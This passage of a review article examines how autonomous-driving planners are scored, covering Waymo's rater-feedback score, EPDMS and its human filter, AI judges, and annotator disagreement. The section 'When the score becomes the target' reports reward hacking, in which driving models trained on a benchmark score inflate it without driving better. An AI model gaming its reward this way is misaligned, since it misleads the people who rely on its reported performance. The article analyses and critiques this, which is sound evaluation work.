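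The scores in the 2025 competition were also close together. Among the entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, they ranged from 7.54 to Poutine's 7.99. Some results reported elsewhere are much lower. Rowe and colleagues got 5.59 from a small general-purpose vision-language model with no training in driving. In a comparison by Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MindVLA-U1*, the two camera-based planners from the nuScenes debate scored 4.45 (VAD, just above the floor) and 5.78 (UniAD).

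UniAD scored higher than VAD even though its displacement error over five seconds was nearly twice as large (10.81 m against 5.81 m). Stronger systems show a similar mismatch. *DriveMA* (2026) lists FROST-Drive with an RFS of 7.856 and a three-second ADE of 2.54 m, while Swin-Trajectory has a lower RFS of 7.543 but an ADE of only 1.21 m. Across 19 submissions, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between RFS and ADE.

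They conclude that the field needs RFS because ADE misses too much. The mismatch between the two measures doesn't establish that alone, because it doesn't show which one is right, but a small simulator check also favoured RFS. It is also unclear which ADE people are comparing. The competition page defines it as distance from the trajectory that raters liked best, while Huang and colleagues say the leaderboard measures distance from the recorded one.

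Waymo isn't running a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page, and scores have risen slightly. *RAP* (2025), which trains a planner on simplified 3D reconstructions of real scenes, reached 8.043. *NTR* reached 8.046 by combining several models, and *DriveMA* reached 8.079. The best published result as of October 2026 is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). It adds a small controller to an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans. The controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the plan.

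Seo and Joa report their score to six decimal places, but a sample of 1,505 scenes doesn't support that much precision. If scores for individual scenes typically vary by about 2 points, the average has a standard error of around 0.05, and the lead over *DriveMA* is 0.056. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than that because all systems face the same scenes, but I wouldn't read much into the order of the top few.

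### When the score becomes the target

Poutine was trained in two stages. In the first, it was trained to predict what drivers do, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's unusual scenes. In the second, it generated eight trajectories at a time for scenes with published ratings, and was adjusted towards those that earned higher rewards. The reward was based on RFS and a check that the output was in the right format.

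This raised Poutine's test score from 7.91 to 7.99. Another entry, AutoVLA, used ADE as the reward and finished at 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from this kind of training mainly to the choice of reward. They may be right, but Poutine was already 0.35 points ahead of AutoVLA's final score before the second stage began, so most of its lead came from something else.

Rowe and colleagues also scored the path the car actually took, as if a system had proposed it. On the validation scenes, that path scored 8.13, and Poutine scored 8.12 before it was trained on the ratings.

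The recorded driving scores below 10 because in some scenes the raters may not have given any trajectory full marks, and in others the car did something they liked less, or something not close enough to any of the three trajectories they rated. A model can therefore score higher than the recorded driving's 8.13. That score isn't a clean measure of human skill either, because in some scenes the car was driving itself. Huang and colleagues overlook this when they claim that MindVLA-U1, with 8.20, "surpasses experienced human drivers for the first time".

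That 8.20 is a validation score, achieved after training with RFS as the only reward. Waymo has released ratings only for the validation scenes, so anyone training on RFS has to use those scenes. Test scores are harder to inflate because Waymo keeps the ratings hidden and limits entrants to six submissions every 30 days. The table compares validation and test scores where both are available, including those of *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026), a system that predicts the driver's intention before planning.

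| Source of the plans | Validation RFS | Test RFS |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 8.13 | not available |
| Rowe and colleagues, before training on RFS | 8.12 | 7.91 |
| *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* | 7.96 | 7.74 |
| *RAP* | 7.91 | 8.04 |
| Huang and colleagues, before training on RFS | 7.83 | 7.77 |
| Huang and colleagues, after training on RFS | 8.20 | 7.87 |
| Seo and Joa, with the controller | 8.30 | 8.14 |

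Training on RFS raised MindVLA-U1's score by 0.37 points on the validation scenes but only 0.10 on the test scenes. Huang and colleagues attribute its lower test score to a different mix of scenes, with more urgent stopping and yielding in the test. They have evidence that the mix differs, and *RAP* scoring higher on the test shows that scenes don't affect every system alike. But a harder test doesn't by itself explain why the gain from training was so much smaller there. Some of the gain on the validation scenes was probably specific to them.

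MindVLA-U1 scored 8.20, but 27% of its validation plans still fell outside every trust region. A system can apparently "surpass" the recorded driving even when, in more than a quarter of scenes, it plans something the raters had neither endorsed nor marked down.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of training more closely. The researchers trained on 338 rated sequences and kept another 100 aside. In one version, the score on the training sequences kept rising to 8.16, while the score on the sequences kept aside peaked at 7.86 and then fell. The researchers call this a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure.

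The researchers were particularly concerned that RFS checks only two moments and that it takes the best match among the three trajectories, so a model can learn to aim for whichever is easiest to match. They built a modified reward that checks every second and blends the three trajectories, giving more weight to those rated higher. With standard RFS as the reward, the best score on the 100 sequences was 7.99. Blending alone raised it to 8.15, while checking every second without blending gave 7.97.

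The extra checks may still be useful despite that last result. Lu and colleagues measured success with standard RFS, which ignores what the car does at one, two and four seconds, so a plan that became safer at those moments wouldn't score higher. For the same reason, testing on new scenes can't reveal every kind of reward hacking. It will expose a model that has memorised the training scenes, but one that has learned to produce good positions only at three and five seconds will still score well.

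The best version in the study, which made the model try eight different manoeuvres per scene, improved from 7.70 to 8.21 on the held-out sequences. The researchers used the same 100 sequences to decide when to stop training, so 8.21 is probably slightly too high. They also report 9.14, but to get it they generated 128 plans per scene and used the raters' scores to choose the best. This has the same flaw as minADE, and the recorded driver got only one attempt.

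Seo and Joa's results also suggest that a system can match the recorded driving without training on the ratings. Before they added their controller, their starting model scored 8.24 on 358 validation scenes. They had only converted Waymo's camera images and the planned trajectories to suit a different vehicle. The controller, trained on 120 other rated scenes, added 0.07, so optimizing for RFS can't explain most of the high score. However, the recorded driving's score of 8.13 comes from the full set of scenes, not just these 358.

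The 8.135 on the test scenes and the 8.13 come from different sets of scenes, so the small difference doesn't show that one beat the other. Waymo withholds the test ratings and the last eight seconds of each test recording, so outside researchers can't calculate what the recorded driving would have scored on the test scenes.

A validation score above 8.13 shows that a system's plans, at two moments, tend to be closer than the recorded car to what the raters liked. If the system had no training on the ratings, that is decent evidence that its plans match the raters' preferences. The same score is weaker evidence after training on RFS, because the training adjusted the system's plans to land in the rectangles, while the recorded driver was trying to get past the obstacle. A more convincing comparison would have new raters judge the system's trajectory against the recorded one without knowing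 which was which.

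## Preferences, acceptable choices and automated judges

Ratings like Waymo's need people to look at every scene, which is slow and expensive. Many benchmarks therefore score plans with fixed rules, usually the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) from the second version of NAVSIM. Its formula doesn't include human opinion, so researchers have tested how often it agrees with people. Some have also trained AI models to judge driving instead.

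### A score made of rules

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, multiply four hard rules together, then multiply the result by a weighted average of five softer measures:

EPDMS = (NC × DAC × DDC × TLC) × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The hard rules are to avoid at-fault collisions (NC), stay on the drivable surface (DAC), drive in the right direction (DDC) and obey traffic lights (TLC). A plan that completely breaks any of these rules scores zero overall. The softer measures are time to collision (TTC), progress (EP), lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort (HC and EC).

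A plan scores 0 for lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise. The progress score is the distance the plan covers divided by the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, covers in the same scene, capped at 1.

Suppose a parked van sticks out into the lane. One plan edges round it, failing lane keeping but making progress of 0.9. Another stays in the middle of the lane behind the van and manages only 0.5. If both get full marks for everything else, their scores are:

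Edging round: (5 + 4.5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.84

Staying behind: (5 + 2.5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.84

Moving off the lane centre carries the same penalty as losing 0.4 of progress, whether the driver was making room for a cyclist or looking at a phone.

Song and colleagues scored the driving of the trained operators who recorded the NAVSIM data. The operators averaged 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. In many low-scoring scenes, they had moved over slightly to pass something or slowed down for a good reason.

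Judging by the averages for each rule, slow progress accounted for roughly four of the ten points the drivers lost on the test scenes, and lane keeping for about one and a half. Traffic lights accounted for nearly three, because the drivers failed that rule in about 3% of scenes and its score multiplies the rest of the score. Trained operators probably don't run that many red lights, so some of those failures are likely errors in the data.

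PDMS, the simpler score from the first version of NAVSIM, has a similar problem. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists the human driver at 94.8 out of 100, with 87.5 for progress and at least 99.9 on every other component. A planner can therefore beat the human only by making more progress. The best of the 23 planners that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested in *PlanContext* scores 95.2, but this is weak evidence that it drives better than the human.

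### Excusing what the human did

The official EPDMS addresses this with a human filter, which Song and colleagues leave out of their formula. If the recorded driver broke a rule in a scene, the scoring program ignores that rule for every plan in the scene. The filter does not apply to the EC comfort check, according to the Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, which documents an open-source version of the score. With the filter, the recorded drivers would get full marks for lane keeping by definition, so the audit overstates how harshly the official score treats a sensible nudge.

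The filter has its own drawback, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". If the recorded driver ran a red light, any planner that also runs it loses no points.

Benchmark scoring rules also affect how planners learn. Developers train some planners to choose from a fixed list of 16,384 trajectories, using the score that the benchmark's code gives each one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, found that the recorded driver failed lane keeping in 9,982 of 103,288 training scenes. In each of those scenes, the code marked all 16,384 trajectories as passing, though typically 14,391 of them would otherwise have failed. Some of the drivers surely had a good reason to leave the lane centre, such as giving a van a little extra room, but that doesn't justify every other way of leaving it.

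Guo and colleagues measured the damage with AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen good example higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A planner trained on these labels sorted trajectories by lane keeping with a typical AUC of 0.98 on new scenes where the filter didn't apply and 0.71 on those where it did.

Brief further training on unfiltered labels raised the lower figure by 0.11 to 0.13 more than the same training on filtered labels did. It also improved lane keeping in the affected scenes but made successive plans less consistent with each other. The two versions' EPDMS scores did not clearly differ, even with the filter turned off for scoring.

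The filter can also hide a broken test. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored a planner that drives straight ahead and ignores all other road users. In one documented software setup, it got 79.6 out of 100, while a replay of the human's driving got 74.0. A numerically unstable step in the simulator was throwing cars kilometres off course, including the recorded human's. The human therefore failed nearly every road and lane rule, so the filter excused everyone's failures on those rules.

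When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step, the human scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. In a smaller test with the filter still on, replacing only the faulty calculation also put the blind planner last, so the numerical fault was the trigger. Without the filter, though, scores would probably have dropped so far that somebody would have noticed. Guo and colleagues found no sign of such large errors in their own setup.

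Results from different papers may not be comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks some scores with an asterisk because they come from code that predates a correction to the filter. Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of a standard numerical library can change the result.

### Which of two trajectories is better?

Song and colleagues built a test from situations in which they thought EPDMS went wrong. Each of its 1,166 pairs contains the trajectory a human drove and an alternative from a large fixed list. In 663 pairs, one trajectory leaves the lane centre and makes more progress than the other, which keeps to the lane. In the remaining 503, the trajectories differ only in progress, and the human is always slower. A single annotator discarded pairs that were too close to judge and labelled the rest.

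They also trained a judge, starting from a small vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text. The judge receives three camera views, an overhead map showing both trajectories, the car's current motion, and the scores for progress and lane keeping. They first trained it on 1,100 examples with reasoning written by GPT-5, then on the training pairs, with a reward for each correct answer.

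| Method | Matches the human label |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| The small VLM before training | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Trained image classifier without a VLM | 64.8% |
| Song and colleagues' trained judge | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human-driven trajectory | 78.2% |

EPDMS agrees with the annotator on 41.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance, but the choice of pairs makes that almost inevitable. In the 503 pairs that differ only in progress, EPDMS must give the faster trajectory the higher score. The annotator preferred the faster one in 199 of them, so EPDMS can't do better than 39.6% there. The overall result is evidence that the rules miss something in these situations, but it doesn't show how often they fail in ordinary driving.

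The last row isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's counts. The annotator preferred the human trajectory in 608 of the 663 lane pairs and 304 of the 503 progress pairs:

(608 + 304) / 1,166 = 78.2%

This rule beats every judge in the table, but it is useless as a judge because it needs to know in advance which trajectory a human drove. When a benchmark compares two planners, no human drove either trajectory, so the rule cannot choose between them.

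A judge could reach an accuracy in the seventies by recognising human driving, for example from its smoothness, without being able to tell whether a nudge was justified. Training would reward this because Song and colleagues assumed that the human trajectory was better in all 2,626 lane pairs used for training, without having anyone label them. That doesn't prove the judge relied on this shortcut. Its accuracy on the 254 test pairs in which the annotator rejected the human trajectory would be much more informative than the overall 76%.

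The GPT-5 results are better evidence that a VLM can apply an expert's standards. When Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 instructions based on the annotator's guidelines, it matched 82% of the labels in the progress pairs, compared with 60.4% for always choosing the human. The annotator had refined those guidelines while labelling, so they may fit these answers unusually well. Even so, much of GPT-5's difficulty seems to have been in working out what the annotator wanted.

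The trained judge is also sensitive to the order of the trajectories, which shouldn't matter. When the researchers swapped the order, its choice stayed the same in 81.8% of pairs. The problem doesn't show up in its accuracy, which was almost identical in both orders (76.0% and 76.5%). These figures imply that the judge was right in both orders for about 67% of pairs, wrong in both for 15%, and changed its choice with the order for the other 18%.

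### Deciding which rules apply

Choosing the better of two trajectories doesn't show whether either is good. For *DriveJudge*, researchers at NVIDIA instead asked annotators whether a piece of recorded driving was reasonable in the circumstances.

Researchers searched more than 300,000 clips for human driving with low rule-based scores and ended up with 33,577 two-second windows. Annotators judged 15.3% of the windows unreasonable, for example because the driver ran a red light, crept too close to pedestrians or stayed too long in the oncoming lane. They saw nothing wrong with the other 85% or so, despite the low scores. Because the researchers selected for low scores, these percentages don't apply to driving in general.

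Their judge keeps the rules but lets a VLM decide which ones are relevant. The VLM sees four moments from the front camera, each next to an overhead map, with the car's path drawn in. It labels each of seven criteria "Useful" or "Questionable", and ordinary software then calculates the score:

score = product of (g·s + 1 − g) over the hard rules × (sum of g·w·s) / (sum of g·w) over the softer ones

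Here, s is a rule's score, w is its weight, and g is 1 if the rule is useful and 0 if it is questionable. A questionable hard rule counts as passed, and a questionable soft rule drops out of the average. With EPDMS's weights, ignoring lane keeping would raise the score for edging round the van from 0.84 to 13.5 / 14 = 0.96.

Nobody labelled which rules applied, so the researchers inferred this from annotators' judgments of the driving. If annotators called the driving reasonable but it scored low on a rule, the researchers treated that rule as irrelevant. If annotators called the driving unreasonable, the researchers kept all the rules. Although the rules were chosen using the annotators' judgments, the resulting scores matched those judgments only 93.8% of the time. One likely reason is that none of the seven criteria covers traffic lights.

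If the VLM sees the car's path before it chooses the rules, it could learn to excuse the car from whichever rule it is about to break. Bad driving still tends to get lower scores in the tests, which suggests that the VLM does more than excuse violations.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "reasonable" | 76.7% | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.7% | 56.6 |
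| EPDMS | 66.9% | 57.7 |
| *DriveJudge*, larger version | 80.9% | 78.9 |

In the accuracy column, a score above 0.7 counts as "reasonable", and AUC is on a scale from 0 to 100. The first row is again calculated from the makeup of the test set. Of the 1,083 windows, 23.3% are unreasonable, so always answering "reasonable" would be right 76.7% of the time.

GPT-5.4, since superseded, has the same accuracy as this constant answer. That is almost ten points higher than the accuracy of EPDMS, but GPT-5.4's AUC is slightly below 50, so its scores don't help distinguish good driving from bad. EPDMS is less accurate because it gives low scores to a lot of driving that annotators accepted, but its scores are slightly more informative.

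*DriveJudge* is only four points more accurate than always giving the same answer, or seven with the best of the three published cut-offs. Its advantage in AUC is much bigger. Keeping the rules also helps. The smaller version of the same VLM had an AUC of 78.0 when it selected rules, compared with 68.7 when it was trained to give a score directly.

Other claims about AI judges need the same check. In *Toward the intelligence evaluation of high-level autonomous vehicles*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate driving and report that it passed a Turing test 86.75% of the time, but a rating that people can't distinguish from a human's may still be wrong.

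A better judge doesn't necessarily change how planners rank. The researchers scored eight versions of recent planners with both EPDMS and *DriveJudge*. All eight scored higher with *DriveJudge*, which is unsurprising because it can drop rules. The rankings were the same except that two adjacent planners, 0.001 apart on the *DriveJudge* score, swapped places. The effects of context may be large in a particular scene but mostly cancel out when planners are compared by average score.

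The researchers also tested their judge on Song and colleagues' pairs, where it matched 82.8% of the labels, compared with 76.3% for the earlier judge. They first removed 304 pairs that they considered ambiguous, which made the test cleaner but also changed it.

Their table includes displacement error, which always selects the human trajectory because its distance from itself is zero. It matches 608 (70.53%) of the remaining 862 labels. The other 254 labels favour the alternative, the same number as in the full set. Unless some labels changed, the annotator had therefore preferred the human trajectory in every removed pair.

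The annotator had also decided exactly 304 progress pairs in favour of the slower human driver. If those were the pairs removed, the faster trajectory is correct in every remaining progress pair, and the test no longer measures whether a judge can recognise justified caution. EPDMS's result fits this explanation. Removing 304 pairs that it got wrong would raise its accuracy from 41.4% to about 56%, and the researchers report 56.5%.

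### More than one right answer

Tang and colleagues built their test of acceptable sets from 29 real driving scenes. They used an image-editing model to place one of 50 unusual objects in the road ahead without changing anything else. The resulting 3,536 images include versions with the other vehicles removed. Each image has its own set of acceptable speed and steering pairs.

The background stays the same, so the test can isolate the object's effect. A driver should slow down and steer round an upright cardboard box but can drive over a flat piece of cardboard. A pothole and a dark stain look similar but require different responses. A driver should nudge away from a dog in the lane, so the correct direction depends on which side the dog is on.

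The main experiment uses a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, that could plausibly run in a car. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200,000 samples of ordinary driving and compared it with their own method, KPA. KPA blends the original model with the fine-tuned one, then adds small trainable modules that can specialise in routine driving, manoeuvres or sudden reactions.

| Model | Ordinary driving | Unusual objects |
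|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B before fine-tuning | 12.4% | 50.3% |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary driving | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| With KPA | 52.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5, not fine-tuned | 40.0% | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at matching ordinary driving but much worse at responding to unusual objects. Someone who compared the versions only on ordinary driving would have chosen the one most likely to mishandle an unusual object such as a fallen tree.

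The small models ranked in the same order on 75 real photographs of unusual situations, scoring 49.3% before fine-tuning, 30.7% after it and 61.3% with KPA. The use of edited images therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although 75 photographs is a small sample.

The results by type of object, for images that include other traffic, help to explain what the models learned.

| Object in the road | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With KPA |
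|---|---|---|---|
| Person or animal | 36.2% | 29.3% | 82.5% |
| Full blockage | 38.3% | 16.9% | 69.7% |
| Harmless object or shadow | 91.0% | 88.3% | 83.7% |
| Road hazard, such as a pothole | 35.6% | 10.9% | 37.9% |
| Solid object, such as a ladder | 30.0% | 11.2% | 22.2% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did well only with harmless objects, apparently because it had learned to carry on as normal, which is usually right in those cases.

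KPA's improvement is less impressive than its overall score suggests, because the model answered "slow down" for 84.7% of the unusual objects. Slowing down in lane is often acceptable for a person, a blockage or a harmless object, and KPA scores well on those types. It scores badly on potholes and ladders, which often require steering, and worse than the original model on solid objects.

Tang and colleagues argue that KPA isn't simply cautious, since it keeps its speed in about half of ordinary scenes. They also calculate that always answering "slow down, keep lane" would score only 24.7% on ordinary driving. That constant answer's score on the unusual objects would be more relevant, and judging by the pattern in the table, it could be fairly high.

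Tang and colleagues write that accuracy on this test "should not be interpreted as a measure of closed-loop driving safety". Braking unnecessarily for a plastic bag can cause a rear-end collision, and a swerve in an acceptable direction can still be too late or too sharp.

Li, Gao and colleagues give a planner the same recorded scene twice, first with the original navigation command and then with a different one. The planner should take the new road if it is within reach, and wait if the turn is further ahead. If there is no such turn, or the car has already passed it, the planner should carry on. It should also finish any sideways manoeuvre already under way.

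The labels in this test depend on context, but they come from rules about the map and the car's motion rather than from experts choosing an answer for each scene. Three reviewers checked a sample of 11,500 results and disagreed with about 0.7% of them. The test therefore measures whether planners respond sensibly to instructions, and only indirectly whether they agree with expert drivers.

A planner that ignored every new command could score very well on a plain average, because only 334 of the 6,450 tests about routes require it to take the new road. Li, Gao and colleagues avoid this by scoring the two kinds of test separately and combining the scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A zero on either kind gives a zero overall, which three of the 23 planners received. The best planner correctly took the new road in 22.5% of cases, and the average was 10.0%.

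They also report a rank correlation of −0.54 between this combined score and PDMS, which would suggest that planners with better rule-based scores respond worse to changed instructions. However, the correlation uses PDMS recalculated on the scenes in their test, and the recalculation lowered the scores of 15 planners by 7 to 12 points while barely changing those of the other eight. Harder scenes alone should have lowered all the planners' scores.

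The eight unaffected planners are also the eight that almost never follow a new command, so the drop may come from the commands supplied during the recalculation. With the planners' usual PDMS, the correlation is about −0.02. A high rule-based score doesn't appear to make a planner worse at following a changed instruction, but it doesn't help predict which planners can follow one.

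## How often drivers and annotators disagree

Every score described so far depends on somebody's view of what the car should have done. If an equally qualified person would have chosen differently, a system can lose points for a decision many experts would have made, or gain points for one many would have rejected.

### Why two good drivers differ

Suppose a traffic light turns amber as two drivers approach it at the same speed and from the same distance. One stops and the other drives through. Both choices may have been fine, or one driver may have made a mistake, such as misjudging the distance. One may have known something the other didn't, for example that a lorry was close behind and might not stop in time. They may also have had different priorities, with one wanting to avoid any risk of crossing on red and the other not wanting to hold people up.

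A percentage of agreement doesn't show why people disagreed, and a tester should respond differently depending on the reason. The tester should correct mistakes, supply missing information, state openly whose priorities the test reflects when priorities differ, and accept both answers when both are fine.

The amber light also shows how much the answer can depend on small details of a scene. Nearly all drivers stop when they are far from the line and carry on when they are close to it. Traffic engineers call the stretch in between the dilemma zone, and usually define it as the distances at which between 10% and 90% of drivers stop. It commonly runs from about 5.5 to 2.5 seconds' travel before the line, or roughly 76 to 35 m at 50 km/h. A test scene from the middle of that zone has no single expert answer, but it would have one if the car were 40 m closer to the line or farther from it.

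Some of the differences between drivers are lasting habits. *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving from 465 people and tested whether software could recognise drivers from the way their cars moved. On drivers outside the training data, the trained models reached an AUC of 0.935, where guessing gives 0.5. The models could have been recognising the car or the type of road, but they still picked up differences between drivers when the researchers compared stretches of driving matched for vehicle model, situation and speed.

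A test built from recordings will therefore reflect the habits of the people who drove the most. In Wang and colleagues' data, ten of the 465 drivers account for 39% of the time the vehicles were moving.

### Twenty-one people and seven choices

Unlike most driving benchmarks, *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues, 2026) includes the votes for each scene. The researchers made seven scenes from nuScenes recordings and drew two possible trajectories in each. Twenty-one people watched both as short videos of a simplified overhead map and chose the one they preferred.

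The researchers compared these votes with the selections of a simple script. The script selects the trajectory with fewer collisions and less driving on the walkway. If the two tie, it selects the one that ends closer to the target, and if they still tie, the shorter one. The last column of the table, calculated from the votes, gives the chance that two randomly chosen participants picked the same trajectory.

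| What the script's choice does | Votes for it | Two participants agree |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids hitting a car | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Stays off the walkway | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Takes the shorter of two safe routes | 19 of 21 | 82% |
| Reaches the target instead of stopping short | 15 of 21 | 57% |
| Ends nearer to a target that neither reaches | 15 of 21 | 57% |
| Avoids hitting a pedestrian | 20 of 21 | 90% |
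| Avoids hitting a cyclist | 13 of 20 | 52% |
| All scenes | 124 of 146 (84.9%) | 77.3% |

The cyclist scene produced the most disagreement, although it should have been one of the easiest. Seven of the 20 people who answered chose the trajectory that hits the cyclist. Pohl and colleagues think the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified picture, which is much more plausible than seven people being willing to hit the cyclist. If so, the disagreement came from missing information, and a clearer picture would have removed most of it.

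The two 15–6 splits look more like differences in priorities, which a clearer picture wouldn't change. Both trajectories were safe, and the researchers suggest that some people preferred a simple, straight path even if it made less progress towards the target.

The votes can't show how people weigh safety against progress, because no scene required a choice between the two. When the researchers changed the script to rank distance to the target above safety, it still matched the same 124 votes. They describe the survey as a benchmark for human preferences, not a representative sample, and seven scenes could hardly support a broader claim.

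### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

The script agreed with the participants more often (84.9%) than they agreed with each other (77.3%). This difference follows from simple arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the script has superhuman judgement.

Suppose 70% of experts would choose A in some scene and 30% would choose B. Two experts agree if both choose A or both choose B:

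0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A system that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time. It beats the experts' agreement with each other by 12 points, and it needs no skill beyond knowing the more popular answer. If a share p of the experts prefers A, where p is more than half, the system's lead is:

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

The lead is positive whenever the experts are split unevenly, and it is largest, at 12.5 points, when three-quarters of them prefer A.

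If 70% of experts choose A in a scene and the rest choose B, a system that copied them perfectly, choosing A and B at the same rates, would agree with a random expert only 58% of the time. A system that always chose A would agree 70% of the time, so a system can score higher by varying less than real drivers do. No system that gives one answer per scene can agree with these experts more than 70% of the time, however well it drives.

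Pohl and colleagues' script chose the more popular trajectory in all seven scenes, so it matched 124 of the 146 votes, the most that any set of choices could have matched. It would still be unfit to drive, because it treats every other road user as stationary and ignores traffic lights, speed limits and lane directions.

Annotators also disagree outside driving. *STRIDE* (2026), which tests whether simulated crowds match a written description of how they should move, reports a check with 50 annotators. Pairs of annotators agreed 66% of the time, and annotators agreed even more strongly with the benchmark's own answers. This is decent evidence that the benchmark's answers are sensible, but it doesn't show that they are better than the annotators' answers.

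Using the majority vote as the label widens the gap. If three experts vote on each scene and each has a 70% chance of choosing A, the majority chooses A 78% of the time. The system that always chooses A scores 78%, while a fourth expert scores only 61% against the same labels. With a very large panel, the majority would always choose A, so the system would score 100% and a typical expert 70%, although both would be making the same choices as before.

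A score above human agreement therefore mostly shows that the test can no longer measure improvement. To find out whether the system is better than the experts, someone has to judge who was right in the scenes where they differ.

### What the datasets report

People agree very well about what a driver did. *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (2018), which describes a set of drives labelled for behaviour such as turns and stops, reports 98% agreement between an outside annotator and an in-house expert. The annotators still found it hard to decide exactly when a behaviour started and ended. Judging what a driver should have done is harder, and most of the datasets used to measure decision agreement offer weaker evidence on it.

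In the fullest account, by Tang and colleagues, three reviewers independently listed every acceptable pair of speed and steering choices for 1,768 images with an unusual object in the road. All three lists were identical for 78.5% of the images. This is a strict standard, since one extra pair on one list counts as a disagreement.

They also report Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators and can give partial credit:

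alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels for the same image. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the whole collection, whether or not they belong to the same image. As with Cohen's kappa, perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Because the labels here are lists, alpha needs a way to measure how far apart two lists are. Tang and colleagues use one called MASI, which multiplies two numbers and subtracts the result from 1:

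distance = 1 − J × M

J is the number of pairs that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on either. M is 1 if the lists are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they merely overlap, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

| One reviewer's list | Another reviewer's list | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down in lane | Slow down in lane | 0 |
| Slow down in lane | Slow down in lane; stop in lane | 0.67 |
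| Slow down in lane; stop in lane | Slow down in lane; slow down and nudge left | 0.89 |
| Slow down and nudge left | Slow down and nudge right | 1 |
| Yield in lane | Stop in lane | 1 |

The distance gives fairly little partial credit, since adding one cautious alternative loses two-thirds of the maximum. It also ignores danger. Disagreeing about which side of a dog to swerve to counts the same as disagreeing about whether to yield or stop.

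Tang and colleagues found an overall alpha of 0.825, which means the reviewers disagreed about a sixth as much as chance would predict. Agreement varied by type of object.

| Object in the road | Images where the lists differed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Person or animal | 20.7% | 0.817 |
| Solid object, such as a ladder | 18.7% | 0.815 |
| Road hazard, such as a pothole | 35.6% | 0.692 |
| Full blockage | 16.6% | 0.783 |
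| Harmless object or shadow | 16.3% | 0.771 |
| All images | 21.5% | 0.825 |

The overall alpha of 0.825 is higher than the alpha for any single type because mixing the types together increases the disagreement expected by chance. Reviewers tend to give very different lists for a fallen tree than for a plastic bag, so part of the overall figure reflects their agreement on the obvious differences between types. The figures for each type are a better guide to how well they agree on the finer decisions.

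Road hazards make up a fifth of the images but a third of the disagreements. Tang and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity about whether to continue carefully in lane, steer round the hazard or stop. That ambiguity may partly explain why the models they tested did badly on potholes, but not why the small models did even worse on ladders and other solid objects, where the reviewers agreed much more.

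Two features of the labelling probably raised these figures. Software proposed acceptable pairs from a template based on the object and its position, and a vision-language model checked them for inconsistencies before the final human review. If the reviewers could see those proposals when they wrote their lists, some of their agreement comes from the template. The images also come from only 29 background scenes, so the reviewers saw the same roads repeatedly and could have developed shared habits.

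Song and colleagues have no comparable figure for their pairs of trajectories, because one person labelled the whole test set. They acknowledge this and say the labels may be biased. Their trained judge matched 76% of the labels, but a second expert might have matched 70% or 95%, so we can't tell whether 76% is good by human standards.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 20,000 clips of unusual situations, with labels for what the vehicle did, why, and how risky the alternatives would have been. Google's Gemini drafted the labels, and experts checked them. Agreement between the drafts and the experts was 84.69% for the decisions and 76.11% for the alternatives. The researchers state clearly that these figures don't measure agreement between annotators.

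It makes sense that the figure is lower for the alternatives, because nobody carried them out and the experts had to sort imagined actions into safe, suboptimal and unsafe. Huang, Liu and colleagues accept that some of the boundaries between these categories depend on driving policy. Both figures may also be too high, because a person who checks a finished draft will probably accept some answers they would never have written themselves.

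### Leaving out the hard cases

Removing the scenes that people disagree about can raise agreement without improving the system's driving. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes, and a system agrees with the experts in 95% of the 800 clear ones and 60% of the 200 contested ones, for a total of 88%. If the researchers drop the contested scenes, the score rises to 95%, but the test omits a fifth of the situations it was meant to cover.

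Researchers can exclude ambiguous cases at several stages. Tang and colleagues chose only background scenes in which a person could decide on the correct action, and left out those where a traffic light, stop sign or queue dominated the decision. In Huang, Liu and colleagues' study, experts corrected what they could and removed any case that stayed ambiguous.

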